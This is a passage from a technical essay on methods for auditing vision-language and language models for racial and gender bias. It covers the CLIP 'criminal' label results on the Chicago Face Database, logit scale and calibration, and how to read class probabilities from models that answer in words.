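| Black men | 89.0 → 49.5 | 99.5 → 79.6 | 12.4 → 77.4 |
| Latino men | 84.1 → 38.5 | 98.1 → 51.0 | 1.9 → 71.2 |
| White men | 62.6 → 26.9 | 89.2 → 33.3 | 8.1 → 61.3 |
| Asian men | 41.8 → 9.6 | 88.9 → 9.6 | 0.0 → 28.8 |
| Black women | 43.8 → 32.7 | 81.5 → 8.2 | 21.2 → 41.3 |
| Latina women | 20.5 → 14.3 | 16.1 → 0.9 | 3.6 → 39.3 |
| White women | 12.8 → 21.1 | 9.4 → 0.6 | 2.2 → 23.3 |
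| Asian women | 7.5 → 1.8 | 10.5 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 7.0 |

Every group's rate rose in ViT-L/14, but in the two smaller architectures the rates fell for every group except White women in ViT-B/16. The 2023 paper's conclusion that scale makes bias worse was based only on ViT-L/14, and the results from all three architectures don't support it as a general rule.

With more training data, ViT-B/32 applied the label "criminal" less often to both Black men and White men, but the gap between them grew from 10 to 46 points. The LAION-400M version had applied the label to nearly every man, which left little room for a difference. The gap also grew in ViT-L/14, from 4 to 16 points, but shrank slightly in ViT-B/16, from 26 to 23.

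Some of the improvement in ViT-B/32 was also a change from one demeaning label to another. The heatmap shows that among Black women, "criminal" fell by 69 points and "suspicious person" rose by 62.

#### What the percentages refer to

The paper's abstract reports that the probability of predicting "criminal" rises by 65 percent for Black men and 69 percent for Latino men in the larger models. These figures are percentage-point increases in the top-1 rate, which rose from 12.4 to 77.4 percent for Black men and from 1.9 to 71.2 percent for Latino men. The relative increase for Black men is more than 500 percent. The abstract also gives declines of 20 and 47 percent for "the smaller base ViT-B models", but these figures are for ViT-B/32 alone. In ViT-B/16, the rate fell by 40 points for Black men and 46 points for Latino men.

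The results section has similar problems. Birhane and colleagues give rates of 77, 71, 61 and 28 percent for Black, Latin, White and Asian "faces" in ViT-L/14, but these rates are for men only. Two sentences later, they give rates of 66, 52, 37 and 24 percent for ViT-B/16, which average the men's and women's rates. They write that Black and Latin people were more likely than White and Asian people to be labeled "criminal" in all the models, but in the LAION-400M version of ViT-L/14 the rate was 1.9 percent for Latino men and 8.1 percent for White men. They also write that "human being" became more common in every group with more data, and later that it became less common in several groups in the large model. The heatmap supports the later statement.

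One passage lists scores close to zero for the animal classes, which contradicts its conclusion that the models assigned the photographs to those classes. The scores are more reliable than that conclusion. The top labels provide very little support for the abstract's finding that animal labels decreased with more data. The heatmap shows a net decrease of three photographs with animal top labels, all in ViT-B/32.

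#### Which models the averages contain

Another complication is that the LAION-400M rates for the smaller models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, appear to be averages over four models each. For example, the ViT-B/32 rate for Black women is 81.49 percent, which would be 84.75 women out of 104, and a count ending in .75 suggests an average of four whole numbers. Based on the paper's list of models, the four for ViT-B/16 appear to be the two ordinary checkpoints and two of a larger variant, ViT-B/16-plus-240, which has 208 million parameters and no LAION-2B counterpart.

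The rate at which ViT-B/16 labels Black women as criminals falls by 11 points in the table above but rises by 9.6 points in the heatmap, which seems to compare single checkpoints. The direction of the change therefore depends on which models go into the average.

The four ViT-B/32 models seem to be two LAION-400M checkpoints, each loaded in two ways. Many of the older checkpoints use an activation function called QuickGELU, and OpenCLIP advises users to load them under a model name that ends in "quickgelu". They also load under the plain name, but the model then uses a slightly different function and is less accurate. The paper lists both checkpoints under both names. Because this error produces no warning, an auditor should check that the model reaches its published accuracy on a standard task before measuring its bias.

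#### Data or something else

The papers attribute the differences between the models to the size of the training set, but other things changed too. LAION's curators lowered the cutoff for matching captions from 0.30 for the smaller collection to 0.28 for the larger, so the larger one may also contain worse matches. The papers also note that batch size, tokenizer and number of training passes probably played a part. For ViT-L/14, the LAION-2B result comes from a single trained model, so testing it on more photographs can't show how much the result would vary if OpenCLIP retrained it from a different random start.

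The same caution applies to patch size. Birhane and colleagues report that models with larger patches predicted "criminal" more often when trained on LAION-400M. But the only model with 14-pixel patches is also the only large one, so either property could explain its low rates. Comparing ViT-B/16 with ViT-B/32 is fairer because they have nearly the same number of parameters.

### Who decides the group labels

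An audit can group people by how they identify themselves or by how others perceive them. Self-reported labels show whether people who identify as Latino, for instance, get different results from people who identify as White. Perceived labels are closer to what the model could be responding to, since it has only the picture.

The Chicago Face Database supports both approaches. The people photographed identified their own race and gender, which the 2023 paper lists as a strength, but the 2024 paper notes that they had to choose from two genders and four races, which leave many people out. The database also includes norming data, which are measurements of each face and ratings by independent judges. *The effect of misophonia on cognitive and social judgments*, a psychology study, selected faces from the database using columns such as "AsianProb" and "BlackProb", which record how raters perceived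 each person's race. An auditor could use such a column to weight the average. A face that 70 percent of raters saw as Latino would count as 0.7 of a photograph in the Latino average, and the auditor would divide the weighted sum by the total weight. Comparing the result with the average for self-identified groups would show how much the choice of label matters.

Errors in identifying ethnicity probably matter most for Latino people. In *Registered report: Social face evaluation*, raters correctly identified the ethnicity of 91 percent of White people, 89 percent of Black people, 80 percent of Asian people and only 60 percent of Latino people. The raters sometimes saw only the eyes, the mouth or the middle of a face, so these figures understate accuracy for full faces, which was 90 percent across all groups.

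Wrong group labels usually make a gap look smaller. If 20 percent of the people in each of two equally large groups carry the other group's label, and the mistakes are unrelated to the model's output, the measured gap is 60 percent of the real one. But the mistakes may well be related to the output. If raters recognise mainly the Latino people who look most typical to them, and the model also treats those people most differently, the raters' labels could make the gap look larger.

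Perceived labels also depend on who the raters are. In *The India Face Set*, Lakshmi, Wittenbrink and colleagues (2021) asked people in India and the United States to rate Indian and White American faces, and each set of raters was better at identifying the ethnicity of faces from its own group. According to *Humans do not perceive conspecifics with a greater exposed sclera as more trustworthy*, 1,087 people rated the original Chicago faces. Of these, 516 described themselves as White and 57 as Latino, while 233 gave no race.

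Letting a model assign the labels adds the model's own errors. When Birhane and coauthors used OpenAI's ViT-L/14 to sort the Chicago portraits into eight combinations of race and gender, it classified 23 of the 56 Latina women as Asian women. The LAION-400M model made this mistake with 7 of them and the LAION-2B model with 10. The two LAION models also classified 4 and 6 of the 52 Latino men, respectively, as Asian men. Birhane and coauthors present these increases as another example of bias getting worse with more data, but three more women and two more men are too few to show it.

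### Controlled portraits and photographs from the web

Everybody in the Chicago portraits wears the same grey T-shirt and looks straight into the camera in front of a white background. The makers also standardised the lighting and colour temperature. The main advantage of such a controlled set is that if the model gives Black men a higher probability of "criminal" than White men, clothing and surroundings cannot be the reason.

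FairFace, which OpenAI used for its first audit of CLIP, contains 108,501 photographs, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Crowd workers judged the race, gender and age of the people in them. The lighting, poses, clothing and settings vary. If photographs of one group more often come from sports events and those of another from weddings, a gap in the results may partly reflect the occasion. But the photographs resemble the ones a deployed model will receive.

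FairFace also gives more precise estimates. OpenAI's 10,000 images would give about 714 per group if they were divided evenly among seven races and two genders. A top-1 rate of 14 percent would then have a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 3.6 points for the 93 Black men in the Chicago set.

Results from the two sets are hard to compare because the audits differed in more than their photographs. Birhane and colleagues cite OpenAI's FairFace test, in which the model assigned demeaning classes to about 14 percent of Black people. In their own 2023 audit of an OpenAI model, 87 percent of all the Chicago faces received one. But OpenAI's class set also contained harmless descriptions of people by race and gender, which the model could choose instead. To isolate the effect of the photographs, an auditor would have to run one model on both sets with the same classes and template.

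Standardisation removes differences in presentation between groups, but not any effect that the shared presentation has on everybody. A photograph of an unsmiling person facing the camera in front of a plain background looks rather like a police photograph. This may have raised the probability of "criminal" for all the Chicago faces, possibly more for some groups than others. The 158 people in the database's first version also posed with happy, angry and fearful expressions, so an auditor could partly test this by comparing smiling and neutral photographs of the same person. Birhane and colleagues used only the neutral ones and suggest varying the expressions in future work.

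#### Face shape and age

The faces themselves still differ across the controlled portraits. In a preliminary analysis, Birhane and colleagues found high correlations between how strongly the models associated a face with "criminal" and two measurements in the norming data, the face's width-to-height ratio and the prominence of the cheekbones. They see this as a possible revival of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces.

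The right measure of demographic parity is the gap between Black and White men without adjustment for face shape. People recognise race partly by some facial features, which Ma, Koltai and colleagues (2018) set out to identify for the same four groups in *Race Signaling Features*. Adjusting for such a feature removes part of the difference the audit is meant to measure. If a model calls more Black men criminals because of the shape of their faces, Black men still receive the label more often. An adjusted gap, which compares only men with similar facial proportions, can help to explain the unadjusted one.

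A group's average age in a probe set mostly depends on who volunteered. The people in the Chicago set are between 17 and 65. If the men in one racial group were younger than those in another, an effect of age on the labels would look like an effect of race. The norming data include ratings of perceived age, so an auditor can check for this and compare groups within narrower age bands.

#### Who is missing

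Lakshmi and colleagues, some of whom helped make the database, describe its participants as a convenience sample of volunteers in the United States. Those who identified as Asian were mostly born there and of East Asian ancestry. The top-1 rate of 28.8 percent for Asian men in the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14 is therefore weak evidence of how the model classifies men from India or Pakistan.

Two extensions fill some of the gaps. The India Face Set contains portraits of 142 people, taken in Delhi under the same procedure as the American portraits, so auditors can use the two sets together. It also records religion and caste, so auditors can test for biases that American categories miss. *Chicago Face Database: Multiracial expansion* (Ma, Kantner and Wittenbrink, 2020) adds portraits of 88 multiracial people.

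A popular probe set may have entered the training data. By 2021, researchers had downloaded the Chicago Face Database more than 7,000 times and used its faces in about 700 published papers. Some of those papers could have put the portraits on web pages that LAION collected images from. If a model was trained on a portrait with a caption, its classification of that portrait might partly reflect the memorized caption. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not check for it. An auditor can search the training data for copies of the probe images or, without access to that data, repeat the audit on new photographs taken under the same conditions.

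## Setting the logit scale and checking calibration

An auditor who averages class probabilities must first choose a logit scale, and the choice changes the size of every gap in mean class probability. Cosines of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.22 give probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 at a scale of 100, but 0.338, 0.334 and 0.328, nearly an even split, at a scale of 1. The order of the classes is the same at every positive scale, so top-1 rates do not depend on the scale.

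At a very high scale, the mean class probability is nearly the same as the top-1 rate. As the scale falls to zero, all the probabilities become equal, as Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) note in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*. The mean class probability then tends to 1/K in every group, where K is the number of classes, and all gaps vanish. For small scales a good approximation is

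p_k ≈ 1/K + (s/K)(c_k − c̄)

where c̄ is the average of the photograph's cosines over all classes. At a low scale, then, a gap in mean class probability is a gap in average relative cosine, multiplied by s/K.

### One gap at three scales

Suppose the classes are "criminal" and "human being", and let d be the cosine for "criminal" minus the cosine for "human being". In group 1, d is −0.01 for everyone. In group 2, it is −0.03 for 90% of people and 0.02 for the other 10%. With two classes, the probability of "criminal" is 1/(1 + exp(−sd)), where s is the logit scale. When s is 100, this probability is 0.269 for everyone in group 1. In group 2, it is 0.047 for 90% of people and 0.881 for the other 10%, which averages 0.131.

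| Logit scale | Mean for group 1 | Mean for group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.438 | +0.037 |
| 100 | 0.269 | 0.131 | +0.138 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.100 | −0.100 |

The gap changes sign at a scale of about 220. At low scales, the mean probability mostly reflects how close a group's photographs are to "criminal" on average, and group 1 is closer. At high scales, it reflects how often "criminal" is the top label, which happens only in group 2. Because the same cosines give opposite gaps at different scales, an auditor who reports one number should also report the scale used to compute it.

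### Why one scale does not suit every model

Scales vary between models. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained 60 small CLIP models with encoders of different sizes, and the learned scales ranged from 57.0 to 92.0. The model with the smallest encoders had a scale of 57.0 after training on 3 million captioned images and 71.1 after training on 12 million. In a medium-sized model, doubling the text encoder's weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, lowered the scale from 87.0 to 79.3. The face with cosines of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.22 has a probability of 0.32 for "suspicious person" at a scale of 57 and 0.27 at a scale of 92.

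An auditor who uses a logit scale of 100 for every model ignores how widely each model spreads its cosines. A model whose cosines for two classes differ by 0.02 produces the same probabilities at a scale of 50 as a model whose cosines differ by 0.01 produces at a scale of 100. In both, the first class is 2.7 times as probable as the second. If the auditor applies 100 to both models, the ratio in the first model rises to 7.4, and any gap between groups may change with it. Birhane and colleagues applied 100 to all their models. This cannot have affected their top-1 rates, but it would have distorted the mean class probabilities of any model that had learned a different scale.

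### Models trained with a sigmoid loss

The comparison is harder with SigLIP, a family of models that Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*. CLIP's training asks which caption in a batch belongs to an image. SigLIP's training asks of every image and caption separately whether they belong together. The model's answer is

σ(tc + b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(tc + b)))

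where c is the cosine, t is a learned scale and b is a learned bias. Zhai and colleagues describe the change as one from "pick the right class" to "rate this pair". The scores for different sentences do not have to add up to one, so a photograph can match several sentences well or none at all.

If a model has t = 100 and b = −12, and a photograph has cosines of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.07 for "human being", "suspicious person" and "animal", the sigmoid scores are 0.119, 0.047 and 0.007. To classify the photograph, users generally apply a softmax to the same logits, according to *BiCLIP* (2026), a paper on adapting such models to new domains. The softmax gives 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, the same as in the CLIP example, because the bias adds the same amount to every logit and cancels. The low sigmoid scores indicate that all three sentences match the photograph poorly, but the softmax probabilities do not.

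Neither set of numbers can be compared directly with CLIP's. An average sigmoid score of 0.047 for "suspicious person" does not mean that a model is less biased than one with an average softmax probability of 0.26. Sigmoid scores are low partly because almost all the image-text pairs used in training are mismatched. A batch of about 16,000 images has only 16,000 correct pairs and 268 million wrong ones, so the model learns to give most pairs a low score.

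Sharma and Dutta (2026) ran into this difference in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* They tested methods that return a list of plausible labels for each image, one of which adds up class probabilities until the total reaches a threshold. With SigLIP's sigmoid scores, which have no fixed total, the lists became so long that they were nearly useless. Sharma and Dutta therefore applied a softmax before comparing SigLIP with CLIP and OpenCLIP. Some models still needed lists two to three times as long as others, which suggests that using softmax for every model does not make their probabilities equivalent.

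### Choosing a scale for the audit

For an audit of one model, the natural choice is the scale the model learned, which its developers store with the weights. This scale gives the probabilities a user would see. It also accounts for the spread of the cosines, because the model learned both together.

To see how much the result depends on the logit scale, the auditor can recalculate the gap in average probability at about twenty scales between 10 and 1,000, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, and plot it. This takes seconds if the cosines are saved. In the example with "criminal" and "human being", the plot would show a positive gap in average probability at every scale from 57 to 100, but a negative gap in top-1 rate.

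The auditor can also skip the softmax and compare raw similarities. In that example, the average difference between the two cosines is −0.010 in group 1 and −0.025 in group 2, a gap of 0.015 that doesn't depend on the logit scale. To compare models, the auditor should divide this gap by the standard deviation of the differences over all photographs, since a cosine difference of 0.01 may be large in one model and small in another. But an average similarity can't show that the model labels one person in ten "criminal". Standardised similarities and top-1 rates together are therefore probably safer for comparing models than mean class probabilities at a common scale.

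### Harmful labels and a missing scale

Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, found that weighting labels by confidence changed the ranking of the models they compared. They used the two Casual Conversations datasets, which together contain more than 70,000 videos labeled for age, gender and apparent skin tone. They cropped the faces and had several CLIP models and BLIP-2, a later vision-language model, classify them. The models chose from the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of object photographs, plus "people" and "face". The researchers marked 20 labels as harmful when applied to a person: 18 kinds of ape and monkey, "pig" and "cockroach".

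A prediction counted as harmful if at least three of the five most probable labels were on that list. This top-5 rule uses only the order of the labels, so the logit scale has no effect on it. The rule is strange for this class set because only two of the labels name a person or a face, so at least three of the top five must be something else even when the model recognises the face perfectly. This partly explains the high rates, but it applies to every group, so it cannot by itself explain the differences between them.

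On the second collection, which has 5,567 participants from seven countries, the average rate of harmful predictions was 72.9 percent for the darkest of six skin types and 21.6 percent for the lightest. BLIP-2 had lower rates, 44.5 and 6.7 percent, but a larger ratio between them. CLIP's ViT-B/32 produced harmful labels more often for cisgender women (57.5 percent) than for cisgender men (27.5 percent), while BLIP-2 produced them more often for the men (45.7 percent) than for the women (33.6 percent).

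Hazirbas and colleagues then weighted each harmful prediction by the average softmax probability of its top five labels. With this weighting, BLIP-2 scored below every CLIP model, and the larger CLIP models scored above the smaller ones. The unweighted rates had shown no consistent pattern by size. They conclude that larger models are more confident in their harmful labels and that BLIP-2's confidence in its harmful labels is "appropriately low".

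The weights depend on the logit scale, but the paper's formula has none and applies the softmax directly to the products of the text and image embeddings. If the embeddings have length one, the scale is 1, and with about 1,000 classes the weights are nearly constant. If the cosines span a range of 0.2, the average probability of the top five labels must lie between 0.0010 and 0.0012, so one model's weights could exceed another's by at most 22 percent. That difference is too small to produce the new order. BLIP-2 would fall below ViT-B/32 among cisgender men only if its weights were less than 60 percent of ViT-B/32's, because ViT-B/32's figure of 27.5 is 60 percent of BLIP-2's 45.7.

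The calculation therefore probably used a logit scale other than 1. If the researchers used each model's learned scale but left it out of the formula, the weights reflect how sharp each model's probabilities are. If they did not normalize the embeddings to length 1, the embedding lengths act as a logit scale that differs between models and even between photographs.

A model with a flat softmax gives low weights to all its predictions, including correct labels for dogs and chairs, so low weights on harmful labels do not show that it is especially unsure of them. Supporting the paper's conclusion would require comparing each model's weights on harmful predictions with its weights on harmless ones. Until someone does this, the unweighted rates are the better evidence, and they do not support ranking BLIP-2 below every CLIP model for every group.

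### Calibration

Calibration offers a way to choose a scale by experiment. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence, the probability of its top label, matches how often that label is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and calculates

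ECE = Σ_m (n_m/n) |acc_m − conf_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, acc_m is the share of them that are correct and conf_m is their average confidence. Suppose 60 photographs have an average confidence of 0.90 and the model gets 48 of them right, which is 80 percent. Another 40 have an average confidence of 0.60, and the model gets 26 right, or 65 percent. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

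Temperature scaling reduces this error by changing only the logit scale. It divides all logits by a number T, chosen to fit a set of labeled photographs. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tried it on nine CLIP models in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*. Two studies from 2026, *Bridging the Confidence Gap* by Liang, Liang and colleagues and *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, provide newer measurements. Both papers study methods that adapt a model to each test image, and they report the unadapted model's results as a baseline.

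| Study | Model | Test data | ECE in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | nine CLIP models | average of three datasets | 3.2 to 26.7, depending on the model |
| Liang and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16 | eleven datasets | 2.0 to 8.2, mean 4.3 |
| Liang and colleagues | SigLIP | the same eleven | 0.7 to 16.0, mean 5.1 |
| *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* | CLIP ViT-B/16 | four harder variants of ImageNet | 3.1 to 8.3, mean 5.0 |

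Levine and colleagues call CLIP miscalibrated and Liang and colleagues call it well calibrated, though they report similar errors for similar models. The two errors above 26 percent come from models with an older architecture and much smaller training sets. SigLIP's range is more of a worry for an auditor, because its error is 0.7 percent on photographs of cars and 16 percent on satellite images. Good calibration on one kind of picture therefore does not guarantee it on another.

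The best temperature, however, seems to carry over fairly well. Levine and colleagues learned one value of T per model on ImageNet and applied it to other datasets and prompts. The best values were about 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another, whether the dataset had ten classes or a thousand. These values reduce a scale of 100 to about 65 and 74, so both models were overconfident at 100. Tu and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked across label sets for 35 vision-language models, and that 40 to 50 labeled photographs were enough to set the temperature. An auditor could therefore find a calibrated scale using a few dozen pictures of ordinary objects. At a scale of 65, the face with a probability of 0.26 for "suspicious person" would instead have a probability of 0.31.

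Levine and colleagues' study included two versions of ViT-L/14, the architecture in which "criminal" became much more common with more training data. At a scale of 100, the ECE was 6.7 percent for the LAION-400M version and 3.2 percent for the LAION-2B version. Learned temperatures reduced these to 1.4 and 2.4 percent. A difference in calibration could therefore explain some of the change in the mean probability of "criminal", but not the rise in its top-1 rate, because changing the scale doesn't change which label ranks first.

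Adapting a model can also change its probabilities much more than its labels. When Liang and colleagues applied test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the prompt separately for each image, average accuracy rose from 64.0 to 65.2 percent while the ECE rose from 4.3 to 11.3 percent. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* reports a method that raised the ECE from 5.0 to 28.5 percent. An audit of a system that uses such a method should run with the method switched on.

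Models that generate text can be even less well calibrated. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a confidence of about 0.999 in all its answers on a question-answering task, with an ECE of 44 percent. Averaging such probabilities would give almost the same result as counting top labels. No single temperature could correct a smaller model, SmolVLM2-500M, which was overconfident on that task but underconfident on another, where it was right 92 percent of the time with confidences mostly between 0.37 and 0.63.

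ECE checks only the probability of the top label, so a low ECE does not show that the probabilities for every class are calibrated. An audit of "criminal" also averages that class's probability over photographs where another class ranked higher. A class-wise ECE checks each class separately, but it too requires knowing which photographs belong to the class.

### Calibration by gender

In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) examined whether calibration differs between groups. They used 25,215 photographs from Visual Genome, a dataset in which annotators had marked objects and people, and inferred gender from words such as "bride" and "groom". For each of 408 objects, they calculated the ECE separately for photographs of men and of women. A model that is equally likely to be right about a necktie on a woman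 and on a man should be equally confident in both cases.

The ECE differed markedly between men and women for many objects in two models that build on CLIP: Detic, which detects objects, and LSeg, which divides a picture into regions. The researchers left out CLIP itself because they had no suitable probabilities for it. A photograph can contain a necktie, a chair and a dog at once, but a softmax would force the probabilities of these labels to sum to one.

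The direction of the differences is uncertain. The paper defines a larger ECE as worse calibration, so a positive difference (men's ECE minus women's) should mean worse calibration for men, but the paper interprets it as better. The workshop version, *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups*, contains the same sentence. The finding that calibration differs is unaffected, but readers should check the sign before saying which group is better calibrated for a particular object.

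Some of the differences may also come from the labels. Hall and colleagues found that annotators had used "necktie" for halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck and are worn by more women than men. A model that recognises only ordinary neckties would then seem to do worse on women.

Two groups can have the same expected calibration error (ECE) even when the model is biased between them. Suppose a model's confidence in "necktie" is 0.1 too high for men and 0.1 too low for women. The ECE is then 0.1 for both groups. An auditor should therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy, with its sign, for each group.

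Chance errors within a bin also increase the ECE, whether accuracy comes out above or below confidence, and these errors tend to be larger in small groups. If a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of 0.5 in a bin, the expected absolute gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.19 with five photographs in the bin and 0.12 with ten. The smaller group would therefore seem to have worse calibration even if the model were equally well calibrated for both groups.

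### Classes with no correct answer

Checking calibration requires the share of predictions that are correct, and no such share exists for "criminal". The neutral class "human being" doesn't solve the problem, because it is correct for every portrait, so a calibrated model would give it an average probability of 1 and leave nothing for the other classes. The softmax treats "criminal" and "human being" as alternatives, even though a criminal is also a human being.

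An auditor could make calibration measurable by defining "criminal" as "has a criminal conviction" and looking up the records, but that would not make a gap acceptable. Suppose 10 percent of the people in one group and 5 percent in another have a conviction, and a model gives each person their group's rate as a probability. The model is perfectly calibrated against the records, but the gap in mean class probability is 0.05 and each person's score depends only on group membership. The records would also reflect whom the police arrest and whom the courts convict.

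An auditor can use calibration to set the logit scale. If a temperature fitted on ordinary objects makes the model's confidence match its accuracy on them, a probability of 0.31 for "suspicious person" means that the label's score leads or trails the other labels' scores by the sort of margin that, for objects, goes with being right about 31 percent of the time. This reading assumes that what holds for objects also holds for faces, which nobody can test for this label.

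## Reading probabilities from models that answer in words

Language models and generative vision-language models write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of scoring a list of classes. Before each token, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which often has around 100,000 entries or more, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. An auditor has to calculate class probabilities from these token probabilities.

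### From tokens to classes

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) describe the procedure for yes-or-no questions and include code in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They asked 35 models whether they agreed with everyday statements, but the steps are the same for a question about a photograph. The prompt ends by telling the model to start its answer with "yes" or "no". The auditor runs the model up to where the answer would begin and applies the softmax to the logits at that position.

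The auditor then lists every token that stands for each answer, because "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are different tokens. For one model, DBRX, the code lists 16 tokens for "yes" and 30 for "no". The probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' probabilities. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) uses the same method for colour words, adding up the probabilities of four variants of "red".

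The two sums may not add up to one, because other openings have some probability, such as the "As" of "As an AI model, I cannot...". Nguyen and colleagues discard this leftover probability and renormalise by dividing p(yes) by p(yes) + p(no). The next table shows this calculation for the question "Is the person in this photograph a criminal?" and two invented photographs.

| | Photograph from group 1 | Photograph from group 2 |
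|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| "yes" | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sum for "yes" | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| "No" | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| "no" | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Sum for "no" | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Leftover | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Renormalised "yes" | 0.25 | 0.10 |

A user who asked many times would see "yes" equally often for both photographs, yet the renormalised probabilities differ by 0.15. The whole difference comes from how often the model gives an answer other than "yes" or "no". Renormalising can also hide a gap. If "yes" and "no" each have probability 0.40 on one photograph and 0.05 on another, "yes" renormalises to 0.5 for both, although the user would see it eight times as often for the first. An auditor should report the raw probability, the renormalised probability and the probability left over for other answers for each group.

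Some researchers drop cases where the model puts too much probability on tokens that aren't valid answers. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) excludes a case from some analyses if the probabilities of the valid answers among the five most probable tokens add up to less than 0.90. This is risky in a bias audit because, if the model avoids the question more often for one group, most of the excluded photographs will come from that group.

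Many class names are longer than one token. The probability of "suspicious person" is the probability of "suspicious" times the probability of "person" after "suspicious". The same 2026 paper handles two-digit numbers this way, and it counts "2" as a complete answer only if the model then stops, so that the probability of "2" does not include the probability of "20". An auditor can avoid multi-token names by listing the classes as options A, B and C and reading the probabilities of the letters. But some models give a higher probability to option A whatever it contains, so the auditor should shuffle the order of the classes.

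### Three readouts and their costs

An auditor can read the next-token probabilities, score each complete answer, or have the model answer repeatedly and count the answers. The table shows how much computation each method takes for the 597 Chicago portraits and eight classes.

| Readout | What the interface must provide | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probability | Probabilities of the next token | 597 short runs |
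| Scored full answers | Probabilities for text the auditor supplies | 4,776 scored answers |
| Repeated samples | Only the written answer | 13,731 answers at 23 per photograph |

Scoring full answers works for class names of any length, but longer names tend to score lower because each additional token multiplies the probability by another number below one. If "thief" has a probability of 0.05 and "suspicious person" has 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, "thief" is slightly ahead. The usual correction takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which leaves "thief" at 0.05 and raises "suspicious person" to 0.20. This can reverse the order of the classes, and the corrected scores are no longer the probabilities that the model would write each answer. Alternative wordings such as "felon" and "a criminal" also take probability away from "criminal".

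Sampling needs the least access. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "yes" exactly as often as its probabilities imply, so even one answer per photograph gives an unbiased estimate of a group's mean class probability. More answers only reduce the noise. For n photographs with r answers each, the variance of the estimated mean is

Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nr)

In the earlier example of 50 photographs with a mean probability of 0.05, the standard error was 0.031 for a yes-or-no count and 0.011 for exact probabilities. Sampling 23 answers per photograph gives a standard error of 0.013. But for a single photograph where "yes" has a probability of 0.05, there is a 31 percent chance that none of the 23 answers will be "yes". *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that measuring rare answers reliably by sampling would take thousands of calls per distribution.

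The sampling settings matter as much as the logit scale does in CLIP. If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" has 0.70, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 produces "yes" only 16 percent of the time. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the most probable token, so counting its answers gives a top-1 rate. Another setting, top-p, removes the least probable tokens before sampling. According to a post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, earlier GPT-5 models had a fixed top-p of 0.98. At that setting, a "yes" whose probability is 0.01 might never appear.

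#### When only sampling is possible

Anyone who can download a model's weights can read all its probabilities, but commercial interfaces vary in how many they provide. Nguyen and colleagues could get probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a token is missing from such a list, the auditor knows only that its probability is no higher than the last one listed. The researchers could get no probabilities from Claude 3, Mistral-Large or Gemini 1.0 Pro, so they asked Claude 3 and Mistral-Large each question 23 times and Gemini 50 times.

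Reasoning models, which write out a long text before they answer, are the most restrictive. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page says that support for settings differs between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models". The forum thread quotes an error message saying that such models do not support log probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got log probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off, but the list came back empty when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. Nguyen and colleagues drew 48 samples per question from GPT-5.

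Asking a model to state its probabilities in words measures something different from its token probabilities. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three models predict how people in different countries would answer the World Values Survey. On 37 percent of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest token probability. The stated percentages were also much more evenly spread and closer to the real distribution of human opinion. That is useful for simulating a survey, but an audit is about the answers the model itself gives.

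### An audit of decisions in text

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) is an early audit of this kind. It tested Claude 2.0, a language model from the researchers' own company, Anthropic. The researchers had a language model write 96 questions about hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa, and kept 70 after reviewing them. "Yes" was always meant to be the favourable answer. Each question described a person, and the researchers varied only the person's age, gender and race. Nine ages, three genders and five races gave 135 versions of each question, or 9,450 prompts in all.

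They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the token right after the prompt. The two added up to more than 0.99 on average, so renormalising changed little. They then took the log-odds,

log(p(yes) / (1 − p(yes)))

and used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic shifted this number relative to a 60-year-old white man. They call the shift the discrimination score. A score of +1.0 multiplies the odds by 2.72, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. Tamkin and colleagues chose log-odds because a gap in plain probabilities shrinks when nearly everyone gets a "yes".

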